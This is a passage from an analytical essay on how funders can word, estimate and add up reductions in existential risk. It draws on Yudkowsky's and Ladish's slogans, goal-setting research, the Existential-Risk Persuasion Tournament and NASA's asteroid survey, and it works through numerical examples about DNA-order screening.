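For existential risk, that means starting with a total for all actors over a whole period and dividing it up. If the total is one basis point this century and ten companies share it equally, each gets a tenth of a basis point for everything it does until 2100. Somebody has to allocate the shares, stop new companies from adding to the total and enforce the limit across borders, which is harder than the arithmetic.

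### Who may accept the risk

HSE's limit for the public applies to risks imposed on people "in the wider interest of society". Parliament discussed the danger at Canvey Island, and ministers made the decision. Koessler and colleagues similarly think that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds for AI, because most of the people at risk have no say in a company's decisions.

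But a British minister can't consent on behalf of people in Brazil, and nobody can ask people who don't exist yet. Even people alive today would choose different ceilings for good reasons. In Jones's simple model with γ at 2, an average American should accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7% in return for 10% growth. The limit rises to 4% for someone with half the average American's consumption and falls to 0.8% for someone with twice the average. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that the decision to deploy transformative AI may rest with a few individuals who are exceptionally willing to take risks.

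The lack of authority is more convincing as an argument about who has to justify themselves than as a strict prohibition, which would rule out every decision that affects extinction risk, including a ban on a technology that might have prevented a pandemic. Someone who wants to add a new danger is asking everyone else to bear it, so they should have to show that the total risk stays below a ceiling accepted by governments representing those people. No such agreement exists for extinction risk. Until one does, a company that announces its own ceiling gives the public useful information about how much risk it is willing to take with their lives, but it doesn't have their permission to take that risk.

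## Wording the goal so that weak plans do not pass

People who judge plans can use a target's numbers, but those who think up the plans are more likely to have in mind a short phrase, such as "reduce existential risk" or "avert extinction". Yudkowsky, who later proposed log odds as a measure, argued in *Trying to Try* (2008) that a small change in such a phrase can make people satisfied far too soon.

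His example is flipping a switch. If you say "I'm going to flip that switch", you mean that you will make a plan that will flip it and then carry it out, though everyone understands that the plan could fail. If you say "I'm going to try to flip that switch" and mean it literally, your goal is to have a plan that might flip it. You reach that goal as soon as you have the plan, whatever happens to the switch.

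A perfectly rational agent would choose the same plan whether its goal was to succeed or to maximise its chance of success. But Yudkowsky thinks people find it far easier to convince themselves that they have maximised their chance than that they will succeed. Someone who wants to "try to make a million dollars" and has one dollar left after lunch can buy a lottery ticket and truthfully say they used everything available, as long as nobody asks whether they should have spent money on lunch. They can also take the first plan that comes to mind, invent a worse one, and conclude that the first is optimal.

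*Trying to Try* offers no data for its argument, and some readers objected that limited effort is often right. One commenter had tried to become a historian and a mathematician, had succeeded only at mathematics, and thought it would have been dumb to give up sleep to save the history career. Another was happy with just trying to understand Yudkowsky's posts, because understanding all of them would take too much time away from work. Someone replied that this isn't the mistake Yudkowsky describes, since the reader knew that more effort wasn't worth it and was only trying the optimal amount. A funder who turns down a plan that costs more than the funding bar allows is in the same position.

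### "Reduce existential risk" or "avert extinction"

In 2022, a commenter on the forum LessWrong applied the argument to existential risk. The commenter thought the word "reduce" makes weak plans easier to accept, because it's easy to believe that almost any plan could reduce existential risk, but harder to believe that a plan could avert extinction without picturing how. Another reader had assumed that people say "reduce" just to be accurate, since nobody can eliminate the risk.

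The commenter also pointed out that people usually fall short of their goals. Someone who tries to avert extinction and falls short may still have reduced the risk, but someone who was only trying to reduce it may have achieved nothing.

This is a good argument for an ambitious goal, but an ambitious goal can still be stated as a reduction. A team that aims to remove ten basis points of risk and gets halfway has removed five. The commenter's complaint applies to goals that say "reduce" without giving a number.

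"Avert extinction" is a worse goal, because one person or one grant rarely decides the outcome. Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10%, and two grants of the same size would lower it to 9.999% and 9.9995%. The first removes twice as much risk, but if an evaluator asks only whether each grant will avert extinction, the answer for both is "almost certainly not". Waiting to see whether humanity survives doesn't help either, because it has about a 90% chance of surviving with or without the grants. The goal would probably be met even if a grant achieved nothing.

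The phrase "avert extinction" may also make reckless plans more attractive. Reducing the risk by a thousandth of a percentage point looks pathetic next to that goal, and a scheme that would prevent extinction outright if it worked looks better. If the scheme has a 5% chance of preventing extinction and a 6% chance of causing it, it should be rejected however the goal is worded. But someone looking for a plan that averts extinction may examine the 5% much more carefully than the 6%.

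### Death with dignity

In April 2022, Yudkowsky suggested that people who share his pessimism about advanced AI should aim to help humanity "die with dignity". Because he measures dignity in log odds, a small real gain earns credit however hopeless the situation. His example is research that might let somebody warn the managers of a dangerous AI project. If the managers hear the warning and go ahead anyway, everyone still dies, but he considers that more dignified than if nobody had tried to produce a warning.

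*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* lists three remedies for despair. You can change your psychology, which would be ideal but rarely works. You can change your beliefs and decide that survival is likely. Or you can change your goal from survival, which either happens or doesn't, to increasing the log odds of survival, which you can do by any amount. Yudkowsky, of the research institute MIRI, prefers the last because someone who talks themselves into one hopeful belief about AI will go on to make bad predictions and silly decisions about other things.

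The false hope he worries about most is the habit of responding to an objection to one's plan by thinking, "If that's true we're doomed anyway, so I may as well assume it's false." One such assumption might be defensible, but people who reason this way keep making more, usually without counting. If five independent assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is about 1 in 3,000, so a plan that depends on all of them is almost certainly useless.

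*Trying to Try* criticizes replacing success with something easier to achieve, so it's a little strange that the same writer later proposed dignity as a goal, which also does this. The 60-second version openly compares the two. Unlike trying to try, a plan earns dignity only if it improves the odds, so a lottery ticket bought to feel better about yourself earns almost none. But the person who scores a plan is usually the person who made it, and the idea of dignity doesn't prevent them from scoring it generously.

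### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish replied the same month in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). He accepted Yudkowsky's aim of raising the log odds but found the slogan depressing, because "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients who choose to end their lives.

Ladish's alternative comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where an "out" is a card that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind and tries only to limit the damage nearly always loses. The better strategy is to work out which draws could still win the game and play as if one of them is coming, even if it probably isn't. For existential risk, Ladish expected people to spend most of their time looking for outs, because they have to find a real one before they can play to it.

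Ladish thought the strategy was the same as Yudkowsky's and only the mindset differed. The comments suggest that people who followed one slogan would sometimes act differently from people who followed the other.

- **Outs that nobody has thought of.** A Magic player knows what is in the deck. Nobody has a list of the ways in which humanity might survive, so someone who plays to the outs they know may wreck others they haven't noticed. One of those could be that the next few years go better than they expect.
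- **Many players.** One reader imagined a hundred people without shared leadership, each playing to a different out, and expected them to work at cross-purposes.
- **Price.** A drastic step might be worth a great deal of pain for a two-point improvement in the odds and not for a fiftieth of a point. If the fiftieth of a point is the best out available, "play to your outs" recommends it anyway.
- **Modest plans.** Someone who knows of no outs can only search for them. Dignity still gives that person a way to choose between two plans that are each almost certain to fail. One commenter compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

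A made-up case shows why a plan's effect should be averaged over all the possibilities. A researcher believes that only a hostile campaign against AI companies can save humanity. If nobody else would have found a solution, the campaign raises the chance of survival by two percentage points. If somebody would have, the campaign ruins their work and lowers the chance by three points. The researcher is "playing to an out", which means counting only the first possibility, and so credits the campaign with two points. But if the two possibilities are equally likely, the campaign lowers the chance of survival by half a point on average. A dull piece of safety research that adds a tenth of a point in both cases is much better.

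Ladish warned against violent plans and against betting on comfortable long shots, but he thought a bigger problem was that too few people were trying to come up with good plans at all. He mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say that everything would fail. A critic replied that a plan can do huge damage far more easily than it can solve the problem, so a few reckless readers could outweigh the motivated ones. Ladish answered that people drawn to destructive plans tend to carry them out badly, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo. That example is not very reassuring, since the cult killed more than a dozen people when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

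For a funder, dignity is the safer of the two attitudes, because under it a plan earns credit for small gains and loses credit for damage. But someone who thinks the risk is 10% doesn't need a slogan for near-certain defeat. Ladish's advice is worth keeping only where it says that a plan should identify the situation in which it would make the difference.

### Evidence from goal-setting research

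Psychologists have tested something close to Yudkowsky's original claim. In 2002, Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed decades of studies comparing people given a specific, difficult goal with people told only to do their best. In the meta-analyses they covered, the people with specific goals did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations, which means the average person in that group outperformed about 66% to 79% of those told to do their best.

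Locke and Latham's explanation is much like his. "Do your best" has no outside standard, so each person decides what counts as their best, and many levels of performance seem acceptable.

The finding holds only when people are committed to the goal, are able to reach it, and have no conflicting goals. No researcher can avert extinction alone, so these studies don't support giving anyone that goal. They give more support to setting a numerical target that a team could reach with effort.

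Specific goals can also do harm. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez et al., 2009) describes how Sears set its car repair staff a sales goal of $147 an hour, and the staff responded by overcharging customers and doing unnecessary repairs. Ordóñez and her three colleagues warned that narrow goals make people neglect whatever the goal leaves out, take bigger risks, cheat, and learn less. Locke and Latham objected that the critique relied too much on anecdotes. Their objection is fair as to how common the harms are, but one case is enough to show that a specific, difficult goal can harm a business.

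Very little of this research resembles work on existential risk. In one study, Latham and a colleague asked logging crews to load their trucks to 94% of the legal weight limit. The crews had been loading them to about 60%, and within months they reached about 90%. Every truck went over a scale, so the crews knew immediately how they were doing. A team working on existential risk may never find out whether it reduced the risk by a basis point or not at all. Specific goals also help less with complex tasks, and people who are still learning a task sometimes do worse with a performance goal than when told to "do your best". They do better if the goal is to find a certain number of workable methods.

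The evidence supports setting specific goals for the countable parts of the work, such as laboratories inspected or faults found in a safety system. These counts are only proxies for risk, and Sears is an example of what can happen when people pursue a proxy too hard.

### Wanting to be the one who helps

A target can also go wrong by rewarding people for their own part in the result. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that wanting to "make a difference", a common phrase in effective altruism, is not always the same as wanting the world to be better, though the two sound alike.

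In the simplest case, a child is drowning and there is room for only one rescuer. Abdullah is better placed to do it, but Jacinta wants to do good herself, so she jumps in first. The child would have been safer with Abdullah. An organisation that insists on running a project when another could run it better makes the same mistake.

Comparing the outcome with what would have happened otherwise solves Jacinta's problem, since her jumping in makes things worse, but it doesn't solve Jon's. Jon will help after a landslide. If the landslide is mild, he will save two people and one will die. If it is severe, he will save six and 14 will die. Jon hopes it's severe, because he would save more people.

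An organisation that earns credit for each basis point of risk it removes benefits from a high estimate of that risk, and it often helps to make the estimate. A plan that halves the risk removes ten percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only one if it is 2%. Someone else should therefore set the baseline.

The wish to make a difference is most harmful when people also dislike the thought of achieving nothing. Suppose that, without your help, ten people will live if a coin lands heads and die if it lands tails. You can choose one of two plans.

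| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors if you do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| Survivors with the first plan | 20 | 10 |
| Survivors with the second plan | 10 | 21 |

Under both plans, there is an even chance that only ten people survive. Otherwise 20 survive under the first plan and 21 under the second, so the second is better for the world. But if the coin lands heads, ten people would live anyway and the second plan saves nobody else, while the first plan saves ten people however the coin lands. Someone who is cautious about their own contribution may well choose the first plan and will defend the choice as risk aversion, although it makes the world no safer.

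Greaves and colleagues think many donors reason this way when they prefer funding global health to reducing existential risk. They distinguish this from risk aversion about the state of the world, which they say might even strengthen the case for preventing catastrophes.

A group can also do worse when each member avoids the risk of failure. Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project, which saves two people and does a small amount of harm, and a risky one, which saves four people or none. If both men choose the risky project, exactly one will succeed, so they are certain to save four people. If both choose the safe project, they also save four people but do some harm. Each man still picks the safe project because he is worried about saving nobody. Research teams that could test rival theories face the same choice if only one theory can be right, and a funder who expects every team to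 show a success will push them all towards the safe project.

The remedy Greaves and colleagues identify, maximising the expected difference, avoids the problems in both cases. *Better difference-making views* proposes other repairs, including one that no longer compares every option with "do nothing". For a target, the expected difference is simpler, and a price per basis point already measures it.

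### Three wordings compared

Suppose a funder with $2 million worries that someone will order the DNA of a dangerous virus from a company that doesn't check its customers. The funder could word the goal in three ways.

| Wording | A weak plan that passes | A good plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduce existential risk from engineered pandemics" | A leaflet that a few officials might read | None |
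| "Remove at least one basis point of existential risk per $40 million spent" | A plan whose proposers have overestimated its effect by a factor of 100 | A useful plan whose effect nobody can estimate |
| "Stop DNA companies from filling dangerous orders for customers they haven't checked" | A perfect system of checks, if attackers can easily make the DNA themselves | A vaccine that would stop the same pandemic |

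The first wording excludes only plans that do nothing or make things worse. The second is far stricter, but anyone seeking funding can meet it by putting optimistic numbers in a spreadsheet. It also doesn't give the team a concrete task. The third does, and an investigator can detect failure by placing a test order and seeing whether it arrives. But a team could fully meet the third goal, at enormous cost, without making humanity noticeably safer.

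The second and third wordings have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use them together. The team's goal is to stop the unchecked orders, and the funder requires a $2 million plan to remove at least a twentieth of a basis point of risk. If unchecked orders account for one basis point of risk this century, the team has to remove at least a twentieth of that risk. If they account for only a hundredth of a basis point, even complete success isn't worth $2 million, and the funder should name a different failure to prevent.

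## Estimating how much a plan reduces the risk

Suppose a plan is meant to lower existential risk this century from 10% to 9.99%, and in 2100 humanity is doing fine. Survival was likely whether or not the plan worked, so someone who started out 50% sure that it would work should now be about 50.003% sure that it did.

Any estimate of how much a plan reduces extinction risk has to rely on evidence other than whether humanity survives, because there is only one humanity and we can't compare its fate with and without the plan. Doctors can make that comparison for a drug by giving it to some patients and not to others.

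### Ten methods

NunoSempere reviewed ten ways of estimating what such work achieves and quickly ruled out three. A randomised trial would need many copies of the world, some with the plan and some without. Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result, would need even more copies. A natural experiment is conceivable, since an evaluator could compare people whom a fellowship barely accepted with people it barely rejected. But suitable cases are rare, and the comparison would show only what happened to the fellows' careers.

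He considers four methods usable:

- Estimate the reduction in risk directly, by following the steps through which the plan is supposed to work.
- Ask several people how much they value different projects relative to one another, and build a scale from the answers. This takes a lot of time, and outsiders can't easily see where the scale came from.
- Count intermediate outputs, such as research papers or meetings with policymakers, and adjust them for quality.
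- Look for facts that settle the decision without a full estimate. Perhaps the organisation does nothing at all, or another project is better in every respect.

The remaining three methods are common but weak. A funder can copy other funders, but if they all do this, each may reject a project because the others did. Two funders who like the same project may each wait for the other to pay for it. Expert intuition works if the experts have good judgment, and NunoSempere accepts it in moderation because there is often nothing better. He rejects scoring rubrics because a plan that scores eight on a checklist needn't be twice as good as one that scores four. The higher-scoring plan may even be worse if the checklist gives too little weight to what matters most.

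He prefers to use intermediate outputs and search for decisive facts. He gives direct estimation only a "maybe" and warns that you may not trust your own numbers by the end. But a funder who pays by the basis point needs direct estimation, because neither of his preferred methods produces a figure in basis points.

### One estimate, step by step

The funder in the DNA example has $2 million and wants to reduce existential risk by at least a twentieth of a basis point with it. Suppose a team offers to write free software that checks DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and that unchecked orders account for one basis point of existential risk this century.

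1. The team has an 80% chance of producing software that works.
2. If it works, there is a 50% chance that the companies that now check nothing will adopt it.
3. If they adopt it, it removes 60% of the risk from unchecked orders. The rest comes from attackers who disguise their orders and from staff who ignore the warnings.

Multiplying the three gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the plan reduces the risk by 0.24 basis points in expectation. It costs about $8 million per basis point and easily meets the minimum.

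Each figure has to be conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. The estimate also has to account for what would have happened without the plan. If there is a one-in-four chance that the companies would have adopted equally good software anyway, the reduction falls to 0.18 basis points.

A reviewer might accept the baseline but doubt the team's three figures, thinking each is equally likely to be right or ten times too high, independently of the others.

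| Figures that are right | Chance | Reduction in basis points |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 8 | 0.24 |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.024 |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.0024 |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.00024 |

The best case reduces the risk a thousand times as much as the worst. The expected reduction is now 0.04 basis points, so the plan costs $50 million per basis point, which exceeds the funder's limit of $40 million. Three quarters of that reduction comes from the top row, so the argument for the plan depends mostly on a one-in-eight chance that the team got everything right.

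The plan's expected reduction is larger if the errors are correlated. If the team is equally likely to be right about all three figures or wrong about all three, the expected reduction is 0.12 basis points and the plan passes again. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the same optimism produced all three figures.

NunoSempere is too hopeful in writing that multiplying many wide ranges often gives a narrower one, so precision at each step often doesn't matter. If three independent figures each have a 90% range whose top is ten times its bottom, and their errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the top of the product's 90% range is about 54 times its bottom. That range is wider than any of the original three, but much narrower than the thousandfold range from multiplying the three tops together and the three bottoms together, because high and low errors partly cancel.

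### The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament

The example assumed one basis point of risk from unchecked orders. Funders often turn to forecasters to estimate the size of a danger. The most thorough attempt to collect forecasters' views is the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. They included experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate, and the rest were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the next year or two.

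Participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade each other. "Catastrophe" meant that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people are left. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that nobody can collect a prize after the world ends, so the organisers mostly rewarded persuasive arguments, correct forecasts of smaller events, and correct guesses about what other participants would predict.

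The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives these median forecasts for 2100:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1% |

The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the median forecasts of extinction were 3% and 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of argument neither side materially moved the other. They think this would be puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if people look for confirmation of what they already believe when nobody can soon prove them wrong. Some participants blamed the format, because they had to argue through written comments. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, and another complained that the organisers had spread the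 debate over 59 questions.

The experts also weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and about half of the experts dropped out.

The format of a question can also greatly change people's estimates. In a related survey, members of the public gave risks about a million times lower when they answered in odds ("1 in 10,000") than in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the tournament's participants were less prone to this. A reader replied that a smaller effect could still matter, since even a thousandfold difference would transform the results.

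### Five hundred basis points of disagreement

The groups' median forecasts of extinction differ by five percentage points, or 500 basis points. A claimed risk reduction of one basis point is therefore 1/500 of that difference.

This disagreement would make an estimate of the plan's effect useless if somebody calculated it by subtracting one forecast of total risk from another. The chain instead estimates the share of a danger that the plan removes. Disagreement about the size of the danger then scales the answer up or down, which is still a serious problem but a more manageable one. A plan that removes a thousandth of all extinction risk would lower it by 0.6 basis points using the experts' median forecast and by 0.1 using the superforecasters'.

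Estimates can vary far more for single dangers. The superforecasters' median chance of extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 was about 0.01%, or one basis point. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over a century, or 333 basis points, though his figure also covers catastrophes short of extinction. Suppose unchecked DNA orders account for a tenth of the danger, and the software plan removes 24% of that tenth. The plan then costs about $83 million per basis point on the superforecasters' figure, twice what the funder will pay, but only $250,000 on Ord's.

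### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts forecasting in their own fields.

Both groups underestimated AI. The experts had given an 8.6% probability, and the superforecasters 2.3%, to AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time they did so in July 2025. Both groups were too hopeful about climate technology. The median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes among the experts and 0.32 million among the superforecasters, but the machines captured only 0.01 million.

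Individual forecasters were much more accurate than educated members of the public, but no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, though there was only weak evidence that it was better than assuming no change. To estimate the chance of a step such as "companies will adopt the software", a funder should therefore start from how often companies have adopted similar software before, ask several people for forecasts, and take the median.

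Accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't show whose view of extinction to trust. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030 and may be more informative.

### Are these numbers fit for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on probability estimates of existential risk from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. You can count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. You can calculate from a reliable theory, but nobody has one for AI. Or you can offer your own judgment, but then the sceptic needs a reason to trust it.

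A good track record doesn't show that a forecaster can estimate very small probabilities accurately. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of everything, but one never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, overestimating it by a factor of 10,000. Yet under one standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart with confidence. By the same formula, a floor of one basis point (0.01%) would require about 10¹⁶ forecasts.

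Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the estimates to be too high. People who worry about extinction are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and a common scoring rule sets no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that then happens. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that experts' feeling that the risk is about 5% doesn't provide one. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers, so a foundation can agree with them and still use forecasts in its own decisions.

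The best reply is that a decision implies a judgment of the risk even if nobody writes down a number. Suppose a safety rule would cost Americans $3.3 billion and remove 1% of the extinction risk from AI. At the earlier figure of $330 billion per basis point, the rule is worth its cost if the risk is above one basis point. An official who accepts those figures but rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk is lower than that. Narayanan and Kapoor also imply a number when they remark that a 15% chance of doom is about a thousand times too high for them to call it optimistic, which puts their limit for optimism at around 1.5 basis points.

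This reply means the official only needs to know which side of the break-even point the risk is on, though it doesn't make any forecast more accurate. The tournament's medians for AI, 38 and 300 basis points, are both far above the break-even point of one basis point, so the $3.3 billion rule is worth having. If the rule cost $330 billion, the break-even point would be 100 basis points, and whether it was worth having would depend on which group's median the official used. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that both medians may be far too high, and the track records can't rule that out. However, they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and as one reader pointed out, uncertainty applies to both sides.

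They are less convincing when they say that anyone who gives these numbers some weight should prefer the forecasting experts to the AI experts because trained forecasters generally do better. The later results showed no such advantage, and the superforecasters did worse on AI progress.

Another reader argued that policymakers need to know what an action changes, which they can't learn from a probability of doom alone. You can estimate the danger from asteroids if nobody does anything, but AI has no such clean starting point, because companies make their systems controllable as part of making them useful. A baseline for one particular plan avoids some of this problem, since nobody has to imagine AI development with no safety work at all.

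### Intermediate measures

Most evaluations measure a proxy for lower risk, such as the number of companies that screen their DNA orders. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as having slow feedback on accuracy and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Even a good proxy may stop tracking the risk once people are rewarded for improving it, a problem usually called Goodhart's law.

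Suppose 100 companies sell DNA without checks, and five of them receive 80% of the dangerous orders. If a funder rewards the team for signing up 90 companies, the team will naturally start with the small, friendly ones. It can honestly reach 90 without signing any of the five, and cover only about 19% of the dangerous orders. The number of companies signed up stopped being a reasonable guide to coverage when they no longer joined for their own reasons and the team began choosing the easiest ones to recruit.

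The simplest protection is to weight the count by risk, so that the five large companies are worth 80 points out of 100 and the other 95 companies share the remaining 20. It also helps if someone outside the team measures the result in a way the team can't prepare for, such as by placing unannounced test orders. The funder should re-estimate the last link in the chain every year or so. If attackers can now make the DNA themselves, signing up another company reduces the risk by less than it used to.

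### Counting asteroids

Asteroid detection is a good example of a countable goal that tracks the danger. In 2005, Congress directed NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. About 25,000 such objects are thought to exist. NASA says completing this catalogue would remove 99% of the risk to people from undetected asteroids.

Scientists can calculate that kind of figure because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor accept asteroids as an exception to their argument for this reason. Asteroids also don't respond to the target, whereas an attacker who learns which companies check their orders will go to one that doesn't.

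NASA missed the deadline by a wide margin. NASA's tally lists 11,373 asteroids larger than 140 metres, with about 14,000 still to find, so the search is about 45% complete. The Washington Times (2026) reported in February that Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, put the figure at about 40%.

NASA is building a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, to finish the search. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) estimates that this will take 10 to 12 years of operation. The projected launch had slipped from 2026 to 2028, although Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter* gives a planned date of September 2027. NASA (2026) was still working on the spacecraft in October 2026. If it launches in 2027 or 2028, the search should reach 90% between about 2037 and 2040, nearly two decades late. Everyone can see how late it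 is because the law set a specific target. If the law had only told NASA to "reduce the risk from asteroids", the agency could have claimed success in 2020.

The 140-metre count is still a poor measure of existential risk. An asteroid of that size could devastate a region, but the ones that might threaten civilisation are over a kilometre wide. NASA has found 874 of those and thinks about 50 remain, so that search is about 95% complete. A funder who cares only about existential risk would learn more from the count of these larger asteroids.

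Detecting an asteroid prevents an impact only if the asteroid is on course to hit the Earth and is found early enough for somebody to deflect it. If its orbit turns out to be harmless, people know more about their danger but are no safer. In 2022, NASA changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, but The Washington Times reported that no deflection system is ready for use. A chain for asteroid detection therefore needs a step for deflection.

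### What a reviewer can check afterwards

Evaluators can check part of the software team's chain if the team writes down its predictions, with dates, before it gets the money. "Our software will catch 95% of a hidden set of dangerous sequences by June 2028" is specific enough to mark right or wrong, unlike "Our software will improve biosecurity."

As each step is completed, the reviewer replaces its estimated probability with the result. If the software works, that probability rises from 80% to 100%, and the expected reduction rises from 0.24 to 0.30 basis points. If the companies then adopt it, the expected reduction rises to 0.60 basis points. If the software never works, the reduction is zero, and the funder shouldn't accept a last-minute claim that the project taught valuable lessons instead.

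The funder needs many predictions to judge whether the original 80% was sensible, because one success isn't enough evidence. This is a good reason to keep all predictions in the same format. If applicants gave 20 different steps an 80% chance each, about 16 should have succeeded. If only eight did, the funder should treat the next 80% estimate as closer to 40%.

The last figure, the 60% of the risk that the software removes, is the hardest to check. The reviewer could test part of it by hiring specialists to try to sneak disguised orders past the software. Forecasters with no stake in the plan can also estimate the share before and after the work. The reviewer should ask them about that share rather than the total risk, which may have changed for unrelated reasons, such as a war or a new technology. If their forecasts barely change, that is only weak evidence against the plan, since four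 months of argument barely changed the tournament's forecasts either.

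## Adding up the contributions of several plans

The forum commenter who objected to the word "reduce" thought it would be wonderful if just a thousand researchers could eliminate existential risk by each cutting it by 0.1%, but didn't expect the world to work that way.

If a thousand researchers each reduce existential risk by 0.1%, their combined effect depends on what the 0.1% is a percentage of. Suppose the risk this century is 20%. If each researcher removes 0.1 percentage points, 200 of them eliminate the risk and the other 800 have nothing left to remove. So the thousand researchers can't each remove 0.1 points on top of what the others remove.

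If each researcher instead removes 0.1% of whatever risk remains, a thousand of them leave 0.999^1000, or about 37%, of the original risk, so it falls from 20% to 7.4%. The first researcher removes two basis points and the last removes about 0.74, even though they are equally skilled.

For small groups, the difference hardly matters. Ten researchers remove 0.996% of the risk, and adding their contributions gives 1%. *Shortcuts With Chained Probabilities* explains why with two independent tries, each with probability p of success. The chance of at least one success is 2p − p², so adding the two probabilities overstates it by p². For two coin flips, adding gives a 100% chance of at least one tails, when the true figure is 75%. But if p is one in a thousand, p² is only one in a million. A funder can therefore add up the effects of ten researchers, but adding would overstate the effect of a whole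 field.

Multiplying makes sense if the researchers strengthen different layers of defence. In the model in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a danger causes extinction only if every layer against it fails, so the probability of extinction is the product of the layers' failure probabilities. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone releases an engineered virus, a 50% chance that it then escapes early containment, and a 20% chance that it then kills everyone. The risk is 1%. Halving the first chance brings the risk to 0.5%, and halving the second as well brings it to 0.25%. Either halving alone would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, so adding the two reductions would wrongly give a remaining risk of zero.

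### Plans that overlap and plans that need each other

The figure of 7.4% is optimistic because it assumes that the thousandth researcher finds work as useful as the first did. People usually do the most useful work first. In the earlier DNA example, signing up one of the five large companies covers 16% of the dangerous orders on average, while signing up one of the other 95 covers about 0.2%. If the second researcher achieves half as much as the first, the third achieves a third as much, and so on, a thousand researchers together remove only about 0.75% of the risk, lowering it from 20% to 19.85%.

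Plans can also duplicate each other. Suppose two teams write the same kind of screening software, and each has an 80% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, at least one team succeeds 96% of the time, so the second team adds 16 percentage points, not 80. If both teams use the same method and would fail for the same reason, the second team adds nothing.

Other plans work only together. A law that requires companies to check DNA orders achieves nothing without software that can do the checking, and the software achieves nothing if no company uses it. A funder who evaluates each plan on its own will reject both.

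The table shows these patterns for two plans, A and B, in basis points.

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Loss from removing A | Loss from removing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated plans | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicates | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful only together | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the losses gives the right total only for the unrelated plans. It gives zero for the duplicates and twice the real reduction for the plans that need each other.

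### When the plans address different dangers

Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each carry an independent 10% risk of extinction this century. Humanity survives both with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. Eliminating the AI risk lowers the total to 10%, a gain of nine percentage points rather than ten, because in a tenth of the cases where AI would have killed everyone, a pandemic would anyway. (Background risk reduces the gain in the same way over many centuries.) Eliminating the pandemic risk afterwards gains the full ten points.

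Reducing one risk by a given amount improves humanity's overall chance of survival more when the other risks are small, and this effect is especially large when the risks are very large. If humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, its overall chance is 1.6%. Raising the 4% by five percentage points brings the overall chance to 3.6%, while raising the 40% by 40 points brings it only to 3.2%.

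People don't find this intuitive. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide a fixed budget among several independent risks. On average, participants spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks humanity was least likely to survive.

A reader of Elga's forum summary pointed out that the chance of surviving all the risks in one of the examples was below 0.08%, and that adding the reductions is close enough if no single risk is above 10%. Elga agreed that the difference is then modest. With a 90% chance of surviving one danger and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first is worth 10% more than the same improvement in the second. At 80% and 99%, it is worth about 24% more. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate of existential risk, and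 overlap between plans that address the same danger can easily matter more.

### Two donors who each claim $200

The forum commenter also worried about double counting. Suppose two donors agree that each will give $100 to a charity only if the other does. Both give, and the charity receives $200. Each donor can truthfully say that the charity would have received nothing without them, so each claims credit for $200, and their claims add up to $400.

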